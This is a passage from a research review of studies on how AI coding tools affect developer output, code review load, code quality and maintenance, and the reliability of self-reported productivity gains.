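Everyone received the order on the same day, so comparing output before and after it can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of pressure. But developers started using AI in different months, so He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, with each developer's own starting month as the dividing line. Because the starting months are staggered, a single event at the company is less likely to distort the result.

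A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate is a combined gain of 46% at the level of use in April 2026. A version that adjusts for the order but not for each calendar month gives larger gains: developers were producing 1.51 times as many pull requests after three months, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. Their output had been flat before they started using AI, which supports the comparison.

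The size of the effect still depends heavily on the method:

| What the estimate compares | Increase in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Company average in April 2026 with early 2025 | 109% |
| Developers before and after starting, averaged over all later months | 42% |
| The same, adjusted for each calendar month | 22% |
| Developers who had started with those who had not yet started (two methods) | 14% and 18% |

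The last row gives estimates from two newer methods that address a known weakness of staggered comparisons. The older methods use developers who started early as the comparison group for those who start later, even though the early group's output may still be rising because of AI. The newer methods compare developers only with people who have not yet started. Their estimates are smaller, and neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

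Output rose steeply in early 2026 even among people who, according to the usage logs, had not started using AI. The newer methods therefore treat that rise as a general change over time, not an effect of AI. The study argues that this understates AI's effect, and the records give this some support, since 36 of the 113 developers whom the logs show as never using AI had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled AI-authored. But output would also have risen among recorded non-users if something other than AI had raised everyone's output. The study is strong evidence that AI increased the number of pull requests, but it does not establish whether the increase was nearer to 15% or 50%.

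The gain was concentrated in newer code. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase could be due to chance. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed the maintainers of large, old projects. However, the company's newer projects also use more modern programming languages, which may explain some of the difference. Engineers at different levels of seniority gained by similar proportions, while managers, many of whom had written little code before, gained most.

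It is also unclear whether output kept rising because developers were learning or because the models were improving. When He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of new models, an invented release in August 2025 appeared to help as much as the real ones did. Demirer and colleagues have better evidence. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the effect on output levelled off for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. That suggests better models explain much of the growth. The distinction matters for forecasts because gains from practice run out once people have learned to use the tools.

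### Heavy and light weeks at Microsoft

Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, tracked 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025 and compared each engineer's output from week to week. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks when they didn't use it, after adjusting for time spent in code editors and web browsers. Output was 39% higher in weeks of moderate use, so heavier use added almost nothing.

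Adjusting for time matters because people code more and use Copilot more in busy weeks. The adjustment also makes the estimate conservative in one respect, because it doesn't count the time saved if Copilot lets an engineer finish early and spend the afternoon on something else.

The comparison assumes that nothing else made engineers both use Copilot more and complete more pull requests in the same week. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, tested this assumption. Using Microsoft's AI features in Word, Excel and similar programs did not predict more pull requests, so general enthusiasm for AI is an unlikely explanation. Teammates' output was only 1% to 2% higher when an engineer used Copilot, which counts against shared deadlines as the cause. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks of heavy Copilot use, so they weren't producing more by neglecting reviews.

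But the result for light use looks too large. Weeks with 1 to 41 Copilot interactions, a count that includes every suggestion the tool made, had 21% more pull requests than weeks with none. In the same model, an extra hour in a code editor is associated with about 2% more, so a few dozen interactions would add as many pull requests as about nine extra hours of coding. Engineers may spend many of their Copilot-free weeks on different work, such as tracking down a difficult fault, which produces few pull requests however long it takes. If so, part of the 40.5% comes from the kind of work engineers were doing and not from Copilot.

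### The queue moves from writing to checking

At the company with the doubling target, total pull requests grew 3.1 times because both the number of developers and their individual output rose. The number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

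Percentages hide how much the amount of work changed. The next table applies the company's figures to a team that starts with 100 pull requests a month and 10 reviewers:

| Per month | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewers | 10 | 15 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 10 | 21 |
| Reviewed by a human | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
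| Not reviewed by any human | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 260 |

If this team's 15 reviewers had kept to their old pace of 10 pull requests each per month, they would have handled 150 of the 310 new pull requests each month and left 160 in a queue. After three months, 480 pull requests would have been waiting, more than three months' work for the reviewers even if nobody wrote any more code. Writing code faster would have lengthened the queue without getting more changes to users.

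The company avoided such a backlog by changing what it expected from a review. People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but less thoroughly. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Late in the period, the company also began automatically approving some changes with only an AI review.

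Changes that still received a careful human review took longer. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-authored ones took slightly less time to write but about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. Among merged pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 at the peak and 73 in 2026. The company's overall times improved in 2026 mainly because fewer changes received a careful human review.

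The lighter checking did not increase visible failures. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault, so this evidence can't rule out problems that take longer to appear.

The trend is different in open-source projects. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests. But the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40% of agents' pull requests. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends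 on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

The extra checking in open source may also fall on a small group. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) found that after Copilot arrived, the most active quarter of contributors reviewed pull requests in more projects. Less active contributors showed no clear change.

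### How reviewers are adapting

In November 2026, Newman, Bird and colleagues published *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a study of a large multinational software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with reviews and 22% said it had become easier. Oversized pull requests had become more common according to 60% and less common according to 13%. Almost half said they more often gave a change less attention than they wanted to.

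Some of the extra work came from authors who had not studied their own code. About half of respondents said authors were more often unable to explain a change than before, and a quarter said this had become less common. One interviewee complained that colleagues in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review". The survey was more positive than the interviews on some points. Respondents said that authors ignored their comments less often than before and that the same mistakes came up less often.

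In the survey, 82% of respondents had already used AI to review code. Most respondents thought it made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with reviews than those who didn't. People with the longest queues have the strongest reason to try AI review, so this difference doesn't mean that it is useless. But AI can't simply take over reviewing, since 54% said that AI reviewers missed some important issues at least half the time.

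Reviewers have responded by changing what they look at. In the survey, 71% said they now concentrate more on higher-level matters, such as whether a change has the right design and solves the right problem, and 14% disagreed. Many teams also try to stop poor code before it reaches a reviewer. Asked to choose the two most helpful changes to how their teams worked, developers most often chose expecting authors to check their own code before submitting it, followed by giving reviewers more information about what the author intended. These are opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not test whether any of these practices shortens queues or catches more faults. Only 9% of the people they contacted responded, and those under the most pressure may have been either more or less likely to do so.

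### From code to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed work further, from lines of code to published releases, using public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a poor comparison group, because many of them may have been using AI privately. These are the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

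| Stage | Autocomplete (2022) | Interactive agents (2025) | Autonomous agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects contributed to | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate |

The headline 180% rise in coding activity is the sum of the three increases in commits. The headline 30% rise in releases adds only two increases, because the researchers could not estimate the effect of autonomous agents on releases. Excluding those agents, commits rose by 145% and releases by 30%, so the gap is somewhat smaller than in the usual comparison but still large.

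Each developer also counts equally in these averages, however little they program. Occasional programmers had the largest percentage gains. For the most active quarter of developers, the three increases in commits add up to about 90%. The total amount of new code therefore grew by much less than 180%.

People may adopt a tool just before a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To see how much this matters, the researchers looked at people who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. These people's commits were up 23% after the same interval. Even if none of that was due to Docker, a similar bias would explain only a fraction of the 109% increase for interactive agents.

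The researchers then looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Android apps and Chrome extensions increased too, but SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, saw little change. The new apps did not bring more use. The total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months was flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

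### What could cause the narrowing

Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the narrowing to human work. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and having much more of one makes up only slightly for a shortage of the other. If the output of one stage is multiplied by *A* and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by:

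(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

They chose the numbers in this formula to fit the results for autocomplete, whose users changed 3.28 times as many lines of code. For that increase, the formula gives 1.55 times as many files, and applying it again to 1.55 gives 1.30 times as many commits. Applying it three more times gives 1.09 times as many releases, close to the measured 1.10. Making *A* infinitely large at the start still gives only 1.09 times as many releases. Like Amdahl's law, the model limits what faster coding alone can achieve, and autocomplete had already reached that limit.

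Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, more than this ceiling. In the model, this can happen only if the agents also help with later stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests. The ceiling therefore applies to tools that only write code, and it rises as AI does more of the other work. The model also assumes that developers don't use the time they save on coding to review and test more, though many would.

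Other explanations don't involve a human bottleneck. A team that publishes a new version every month can double the improvements in each version without publishing more often, and a count of releases wouldn't show this. The estimate also leaves out everyone who published no release in the 11 weeks before adopting AI. They made up most of the sample, and they would include anyone who released their first program because AI made it possible.

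Some of the extra code may have been experiments or personal tools that were never meant for release. Releases also take time, and the increase for interactive agents was still building gradually during the study's 30 weeks. Flat downloads are even harder to interpret. The new apps may be poor, but people also have limited time to find and use apps, so doubling the number of good apps would not double downloads.

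Only the explanation based on human work implies that faster review and testing would produce many more releases. The strongest evidence for it comes from code review, where the company with the doubling target had direct records of reviewers falling behind. For releases and downloads, the other explanations are about as plausible.

### A lasting limit or a habit

Some people expect review to limit the gains from AI for a long time, because somebody has to understand a change before a team can rely on it. The best evidence is that the typical reviewer at the company commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the review load doubled. AI tools had made writing code much faster but had not helped people examine more code closely. Newman and colleagues' interviewees also said that review is how they keep up with what is in the product. If people stop reviewing, they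 may become worse at judging the changes that still need a human decision.

Others see human review as a habit from a time when people wrote all the code. Before the AI surge, reviewers at the company were already approving about half of pull requests without comment, so much of the human review may have been a formality. The company then stopped reviewing many changes by hand and saw no rise in its revert rate. StrongDM, a software company, goes further and tells its agents that humans must not review code. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, quotes Demirer as saying that AI tools can resolve process bottlenecks that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

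That exception covers much of code review. An automated reviewer can check whether code follows the team's conventions or handles an error correctly, and it will probably take over most such checks. It can't tell whether a change is what the team wanted if nobody has written that down. Organizations also disagree about how much risk to accept. Debian, which maintains a widely used operating system, has guidelines that require human review of every pull request, partly for security and partly because it wants a person to be responsible.

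The company's experience shows that a shortage of reviewers need not stop an organization from merging twice as many changes, because it can decide to review them less. A forecast that assumes human review will always limit output could therefore underestimate how quickly output will grow. But the number of changes that people examined closely grew by much less than the number merged, so the doubling shows only that the company could produce and accept more code. To find out what the company gave up by reviewing less, researchers would have to randomly assign changes to human or AI-only review and count the faults that surfaced over the following months, which was not done in any of these studies.

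## Does the code hold up? Bugs, security and maintainability

He and colleagues found no rise in reverts at the company with the doubling target, even though people there reviewed code less carefully. That is reassuring about faults that show up quickly. But teams work on code for years after merging it, so a change that saves time today can still cause extra work later.

The extra work includes finding and repairing each defect. If a programmer copies a block of code instead of reusing it, any later change to the block has to be made in both places. Needlessly complex code takes longer to read every time someone edits it. And if an agent wrote the code and nobody studied it, the team has to work out how it functions before they can change it safely. Programmers call these obligations technical debt, because the team gets the benefit of a shortcut now and has to do the extra work later.

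### How much extra upkeep cancels the gain

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, cite an analysis by Boehm that puts maintenance at about 70% of the total cost of software. Suppose, then, that a feature takes 30 hours to write and 70 hours to maintain over its lifetime. With AI, the developer writes it 30% sooner, in 21 hours. The net effect depends on what happens to the other 70:

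| Rise in maintenance time | Writing | Maintenance | Total hours | Overall speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 70 | 91 | 1.10 |
| 5% | 21 | 73.5 | 94.5 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 21 | 77 | 98 | 1.02 |
| 13% | 21 | 79 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 21 | 84 | 105 | 0.95 |

The gain disappears if maintenance takes 13% longer, because the 9 hours saved are 13% of the 70 hours spent on maintenance. Code that people throw away after a week needs almost no maintenance, so nearly all of the saving remains. AI can also help with maintenance. If it made each repair 30% quicker too, the amount of maintenance work could grow by 61% before the total passed 100 hours.

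### What each measure misses

Nobody has followed AI-written code for a whole lifetime, so researchers use measures that are available sooner:

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts | Merged changes that someone later took out | Faults that nobody has noticed, or that people repaired without removing the change |
| Later fixes | Changes that repair earlier code | Undiscovered faults, and repairs hidden inside other changes |
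| Static-analysis warnings | Suspicious patterns that a program finds without running the code | Whether a pattern does any harm, and whether the code does what users wanted |
| Complexity | Features that make code hard to follow, such as branches and nested loops | Whether the problem needed them |
| Churn | How soon people change or delete new code | Why they changed it |

It is hard even to tell a repair from an improvement. Researchers often search change descriptions for keywords. In one check by Rahman and colleagues, the keyword "auth" also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their work. As a result, 30% of the changes to agents' code appeared to be preventive maintenance, compared with 19% for human code. The difference largely disappeared when the search matched only whole words.

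### Projects that adopted Cursor

Hao He also led *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of open-source software. The researchers identified 806 GitHub projects that had started using Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and took each starting date from a Cursor configuration file in the project's records. They then used difference-in-differences to compare these projects month by month, until August 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor.

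The gain in speed from Cursor lasted two months. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and by about 15% in the second, and lines added peaked at nearly four times the number expected without Cursor. After the second month, neither measure was clearly higher than in the comparison projects. The effects on quality lasted longer. On average after adoption, projects had 30% more static-analysis warnings and 42% more complexity, while duplication did not clearly change.

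Much of the increase came from having more code, since both measures are totals for the whole project. In a second model that adjusted for each project's size and recent growth, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects.

The researchers suggest that technical debt then slowed the projects down. Their estimates imply that it can explain only part of the lost speed, because complexity would have to roughly quadruple, or warnings reach about six times their old level, to cancel Cursor's initial boost. Another likely reason is that people stopped using Cursor. A configuration file shows only that somebody tried the tool. Output was still higher in months when developers edited those files, although those may simply have been busy months.

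The gain from later tools has lasted longer. At the company with the doubling target, output kept rising over nine months of AI use. The two-month limit is therefore a poor guide to current agents, but faster coding could well still be linked to larger, more complex projects.

### Code handed to another developer

A warning or a complexity score is only a sign that upkeep may take longer. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured how long upkeep took. In the first phase of the experiment, which ran from October 2024 to January 2025, developers produced 76 working versions of a new feature for a small Java web application, 39 of them with AI, most often Copilot or ChatGPT. In the second phase, 75 other developers, most of them professionals, were each randomly assigned one of these versions to extend without AI.

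People who extended the AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and those who extended the other code took 173. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.56), with a 95% range from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. Code quality after the second phase was nearly the same, at 8.49 and 8.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. Borg works for CodeScene, the company behind that quality score, but the timings don't depend on the score.

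An extra 38 minutes would be a 22% increase, well above the 13% that cancels the gain in the example above. The experiment found no penalty, but it was too small to rule out one that would cancel the time saved in writing. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

The two kinds of code may also have had different weaknesses. Of the people who extended AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complicated part of it worse, compared with 31% of those who extended code written without AI. But the second group more often added functions that passed around many separate numbers and pieces of text, which can make code harder to follow.

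### Why the two studies can differ

Borg and colleagues tested how hard it is to extend one feature, while the Cursor study followed whole projects as code accumulated. One developer in Borg's experiment added 10,788 lines with AI, mostly comments, tests and a large ready-made library, while nobody who wrote the same feature without AI added more than 660. That developer's version received the second-highest quality score of the first phase. Each part of such a program may be easy to read, but the team has more code to search, test and update.

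The experiment also filtered out some bad code, because developers received only versions that had passed a set of tests. Its participants were mostly experienced professionals. Half of the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer, so many probably had little independent review. Cursor could also edit many files at once, while many of the experiment's participants used Copilot to complete code as they typed.

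The two results are compatible if AI-assisted code was about as easy to work with, line for line, as code written without AI, but there was more of it. Maintenance work would then grow roughly with the amount of code, and the extra code would be worth that work only if it did something useful.

### Bugs and rewriting in agents' code

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from coding agents with 2,275 from people in popular Python projects, using data up to November 2025. The agents' changes were no more likely to introduce bugs than people's, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

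Xia and Miller (2026) found more cause for concern in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, which tracked every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Overall, people and agents replaced or deleted agents' lines at about the same rate as human lines, but they did so to fix something 1.49 times as often. If a third of maintenance time goes on fixing faults and that third grew by 49%, total maintenance would rise by 16%, enough to cancel the gain in the example. This estimate is rough because the study counted lines, not hours.

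Other results are mixed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix within 30 days. Kraishan found that no agent's code changed more than human code after merging, and that Claude Code's changed least.

Rahman and colleagues tested whether such disagreements come from the methods. They analysed 854,139 lines of code, which 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 projects, in 88 ways. Code from agents working under human supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, which carries out whole tasks by itself, the result depended on the statistical method. When every line was treated as separate evidence, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects found that Devin's code was modified sooner. Only 3 did after allowing for the fact that one change can rewrite thousands of lines in the same project.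 Rahman and colleagues also applied Xia and Miller's approach to their own data, and the result about fixes depended on how they identified a fix.

Results also depend on how long a study follows the code. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, found that agents' code had no advantage in the first three weeks, the period covered by another study that had found human code more durable. Within two weeks of merging, developers had modified about 8% of the supervised agents' lines, 12% of Devin's and 10% of human lines. Teams therefore don't discard most agent-written code soon after accepting it. But code can also last because nobody uses it or because developers are afraid to change it, so durability is weak evidence of quality.

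The code-analysis company GitClear reported that churn and duplication rose after Copilot appeared. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) points out that GitClear could not tell which code people had written with AI, so something else may have caused the rise. It also cites a study of projects with explicit traces of AI use, which found no significant change in churn.

### Security flaws

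Ordinary tests are poor at finding security flaws because they mainly check that a program does what it should. A page that shows customers their invoices could pass every test and still let them see other people's invoices by changing a number in the web address. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* cites Schreiber and Tippe (2025), who found that AI-generated code often contained weaknesses of this general kind even when it passed its functional tests.

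It is less clear whether people would have written safer code. Rahman and colleagues cite two studies in which AI-generated code often contained vulnerabilities and another that found it was not demonstrably worse than human code. Experiments on whether programmers write more secure code with AI have also had conflicting results. Much of this research tested early versions of Codex, Copilot or ChatGPT, which could not inspect a whole project or run its tests. The Cursor study is more recent, but its count of warnings combines security problems with other kinds, so the 30% increase doesn't show whether security got worse.

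Even if AI-written code has the same number of flaws per thousand lines as human-written code, a team that produces twice as much code will have about twice as many flaws to find. Those flaws would be harder to find if the team reviewed less of the code by hand, unless automated checks improved enough to compensate.

### Who does the repairs

Upkeep can also fall on people other than those who save time. Xu, Medappa and colleagues studied Microsoft's open-source projects around the preview of Copilot in 2021. They compared programming languages that the preview officially supported with those it didn't. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits. The most experienced contributors reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more rework before merging.

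Extra reviewing probably explains only part of the experienced developers' lost output. If they had split their time equally between reviewing and coding, 6.5% more reviewing would have taken 6.5% of their coding time, about a third of the drop. The researchers inferred access to Copilot from the programming language, so other changes affecting particular languages could also have contributed to the drop.

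Checking reports of faults can also take up experts' time. In January 2026 the open-source project cURL stopped paying for reports of security flaws because AI-generated reports were overwhelming the people who checked them. Agents may take over some of the repair work, but Rahman and colleagues found that, by every measure they used, people still made most of the later changes to agents' code.

### Losing track of how the code works

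Code is harder to maintain when people don't understand it well. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls one form of this problem "cognitive debt". Signs of it appear in the trials by Shen and Tamkin and by Balepur and colleagues, where AI users scored lower, and in Newman and colleagues' survey, which includes reports of developers who could not explain their own changes.

The experiment by Borg and colleagues could not measure whether later changes take longer when the original author understands the code less, because someone new took over the code in both groups. In an ordinary team, the author often makes the next change too. In METR's comparison, outside contractors took many times as long as the staff who knew the code. If delegating to an agent leaves authors knowing only a little more about their code than a contractor would, later changes could take much longer, even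 when the code is easy to read.

AI can also help people understand unfamiliar code. Eight participants in the first phase of the experiment said they had used it to learn the programming tools or the project, and two of them then wrote the new code by hand. A team that can ask an agent to explain a program may need to remember less about it. But the agent won't be able to explain why the team made a decision if nobody recorded the reason.

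### The age of the evidence

Most of this evidence concerns tools that developers have since replaced. Xu and colleagues studied the first preview of Copilot, Borg and colleagues tested the assistants of late 2024, and the Cursor data end in August 2025. Rahman and colleagues analysed pull requests from before August 2025. Only Xia and Miller's study and the records of the company with the doubling target extend into 2026.

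Newer models may make fewer mistakes per line, but teams also give them larger tasks and read less of the resulting code. Maintainability takes years to observe, and today's agents have been writing code for at most a few months.

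## Do self-reports and code counts measure value?

METR's second trial showed how hard it has become to time people working without AI. A company can survey its staff in a week and count their code at any time, so forecasters increasingly rely on self-reports and code counts.

People can misjudge their own speed, as METR's first trial showed, and code counts include both useful and worthless lines. AI also changes which tasks people choose to do, so two people with the same gain can give very different self-reports that are both correct.

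### One engineer, three gains

In May 2026 METR illustrated this with an engineer who works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests. Each takes an hour, so a day produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still divides the day equally, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. There are three ways to calculate the gain:

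| Gain | What it compares | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On old tasks | Time for the old day's work, without and with AI | 8 hours ÷ 6 hours | 1.33 |
| In value | Value of the new day's work and the old day's | √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4) | 1.41 |
| On new tasks | Time for the new day's work, without and with AI | 12 hours ÷ 8 hours | 1.50 |

To calculate the gain in value, METR assumed that a day's value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. Under that formula, a day with pull requests but no documents has no value, so the engineer does best by producing both.

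A different formula would change the middle figure, but it would usually stay between the other two. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the following ordering for people who always choose the most valuable mix of tasks, provided that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much:

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

In the example, the old day's work takes six hours with AI, so the engineer could do 1.33 times as much of everything in eight hours. If the engineer prefers another mix, it must be worth at least that much, so the new day is worth at least 1.33 times the old one. Without AI, the new day's work would take 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two thirds of it in the old day. The engineer chose four of each instead, so the old day was worth at least two thirds of the new one, which means the new day is worth at most 1.5 times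 the old one.

The range is wider when AI speeds up a task more. If a pull request took five hours before AI and takes one now, the three gains are 1.67, 2.24 and 3.

The ordering can fail when people don't choose the most valuable mix of tasks, perhaps because they misjudge where AI helps or are still learning to use it. Suppose the engineer enjoys working with the agent so much that they now produce two documents and 12 pull requests a day. The gain on new tasks rises to 1.75, but the value gain falls to 1.22, below the gain on old tasks.

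### Work that was hardly worth doing

The gain on new tasks is most misleading when AI lets people quickly do tasks they would never have done by hand, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". Suppose an academic spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on work that AI doesn't speed up, and the other four building a website that would have taken 120 hours without AI. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the gain on new tasks is 156/40, or 3.9.

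The value gain is probably much smaller. The academic never built the website by hand, which suggests it was worth less than 120 hours of other work. The academic has built it now, which suggests it is worth at least four hours. The value gain could therefore be anywhere from a factor of 1 to a factor of 3.9. If the website is worth six hours of other work, the week is worth 42 hours instead of 40, a factor of only 1.05.

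Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them started making personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first try. Doing months of work in minutes felt like an enormous gain, but the author had not thought these apps worth making with earlier tools. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that such tasks partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

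Some work of this kind is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Customers presumably benefited, but the fixes were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's time, since Anthropic hadn't assigned anyone to make them earlier.

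Estimates from agent transcripts can be equally large. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR used an AI judge to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff. METR then compared these estimates with the time the staff had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. They apply only to new tasks for which people chose to use Claude Code, so even the highest figure is compatible with a modest gain in value.

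### What 349 technical workers reported

METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had programmed for 12 years but had used coding agents for only seven months. METR recruited them through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, so those with strong opinions about AI may be overrepresented.

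The survey had one question about speed and three about value. The first value question asked how many months people would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. The second asked how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The third asked what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI.

The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. The higher figure for speed fits METR's ordering, but METR had expected a larger gap because of tasks like the academic's website.

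Respondents' answers about value were not very consistent. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say they would have produced about half the value in one month without it, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers to those two questions. METR also expected people to say they would need more copies of themselves than months, because a team loses time to coordination, but it found no clear sign of that. Many respondents may have had only a general impression of being more productive and converted it into numbers differently each time.

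METR asked about three dates using the same wording. Respondents reported median value gains of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. They gave the March 2025 figure from memory, and it covers roughly the period of METR's first trial, so it may be an overestimate too.

If the first two answers are right, the gain (the factor minus 1) doubled about every seven months, which is fairly close to the five months in Kokotajlo's forecast. But the respondents expected much slower growth from then on. They forecast that the factor would rise from 2 to 2.5 in a year, while a gain that doubles every five months would raise it to more than 6. However, they were estimating the value of all their work, and Kokotajlo's figure is for coding speed.

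METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff knew about its earlier findings and corrected for overconfidence. If so, other people's answers are probably too high. But the staff may have corrected too much, or had fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps most.

METR also examined the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results of two people's work, and was confident that both had overstated their gain. It doubted that agents could do what two others described. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this had increased the quantity of work more than its value. The last two gave too little information to judge. The check is a good reason to distrust extreme answers and to prefer medians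 to averages, but it doesn't show that a typical answer of 2 is too high.

Some evidence suggests that people would pay for the benefit they report. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because nobody had to pay and partly because employers receive much of the value. The salaries were also estimates made by Claude.

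### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

Anthropic has published several surveys of its own employees. In 2025, 132 engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. For the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked 18 technical staff, most of them among its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, to spend more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks. A comment under the blog post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the results of a similar survey for Opus 4.6, and Favaro and Clark's essay reports the poll for Mythos Preview.

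| Survey | Respondents | Reported productivity factor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude at work, 2025 | 132 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | median 2, mean 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | mean 2.5, from 1.3 to 8 |
| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 | median 4 |

The mean fell from 3.2 to 2.5 when a newer model came out, probably more because the surveys were small than because of any difference between the models. Among 16 people, a single answer of 8 can raise the mean from about 2.2 to 2.5. Lifland and colleagues argue that a constant exaggeration would not change the trend, but this is true only if similar people answer the same question each time. Anthropic's surveys range from a few heavy users to whole research teams.

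The questions a survey asks can also affect the answers. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* first asked respondents for their names, which might have discouraged some from admitting that the company's product didn't help them. It also asked staff how much they had used AI 12 months earlier, so the reported growth in use depends partly on their memory.

The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview is particularly hard to interpret. According to the essay, staff compared their output with and without AI on projects they would have worked on regardless. Taken literally, this comparison measures the gain on old tasks, so an accurate answer of 4 would mean the value gain was at least 4. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think instead about the tasks they now do with AI. In that case, even if they judge the times correctly, the value gain could be at most 4.

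Redwood Research, which published the blog post, complained that Anthropic had first reported the figure without explaining the question. A fourfold gain could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. It could also mean that AI is as useful as four times as many employees, which is worth much less, or only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. The post's author guessed that the gain in the first sense was about 1.55-fold, and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

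### Eight times as many lines

Code counts don't depend on anyone's opinion. Compared with the years before agents, the average contributor at Anthropic merged about 2.5 times as many lines in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as many in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times as many in the second. A contributor is anyone who has written merged code in the past 12 months. A few people who merge huge amounts can raise the average.

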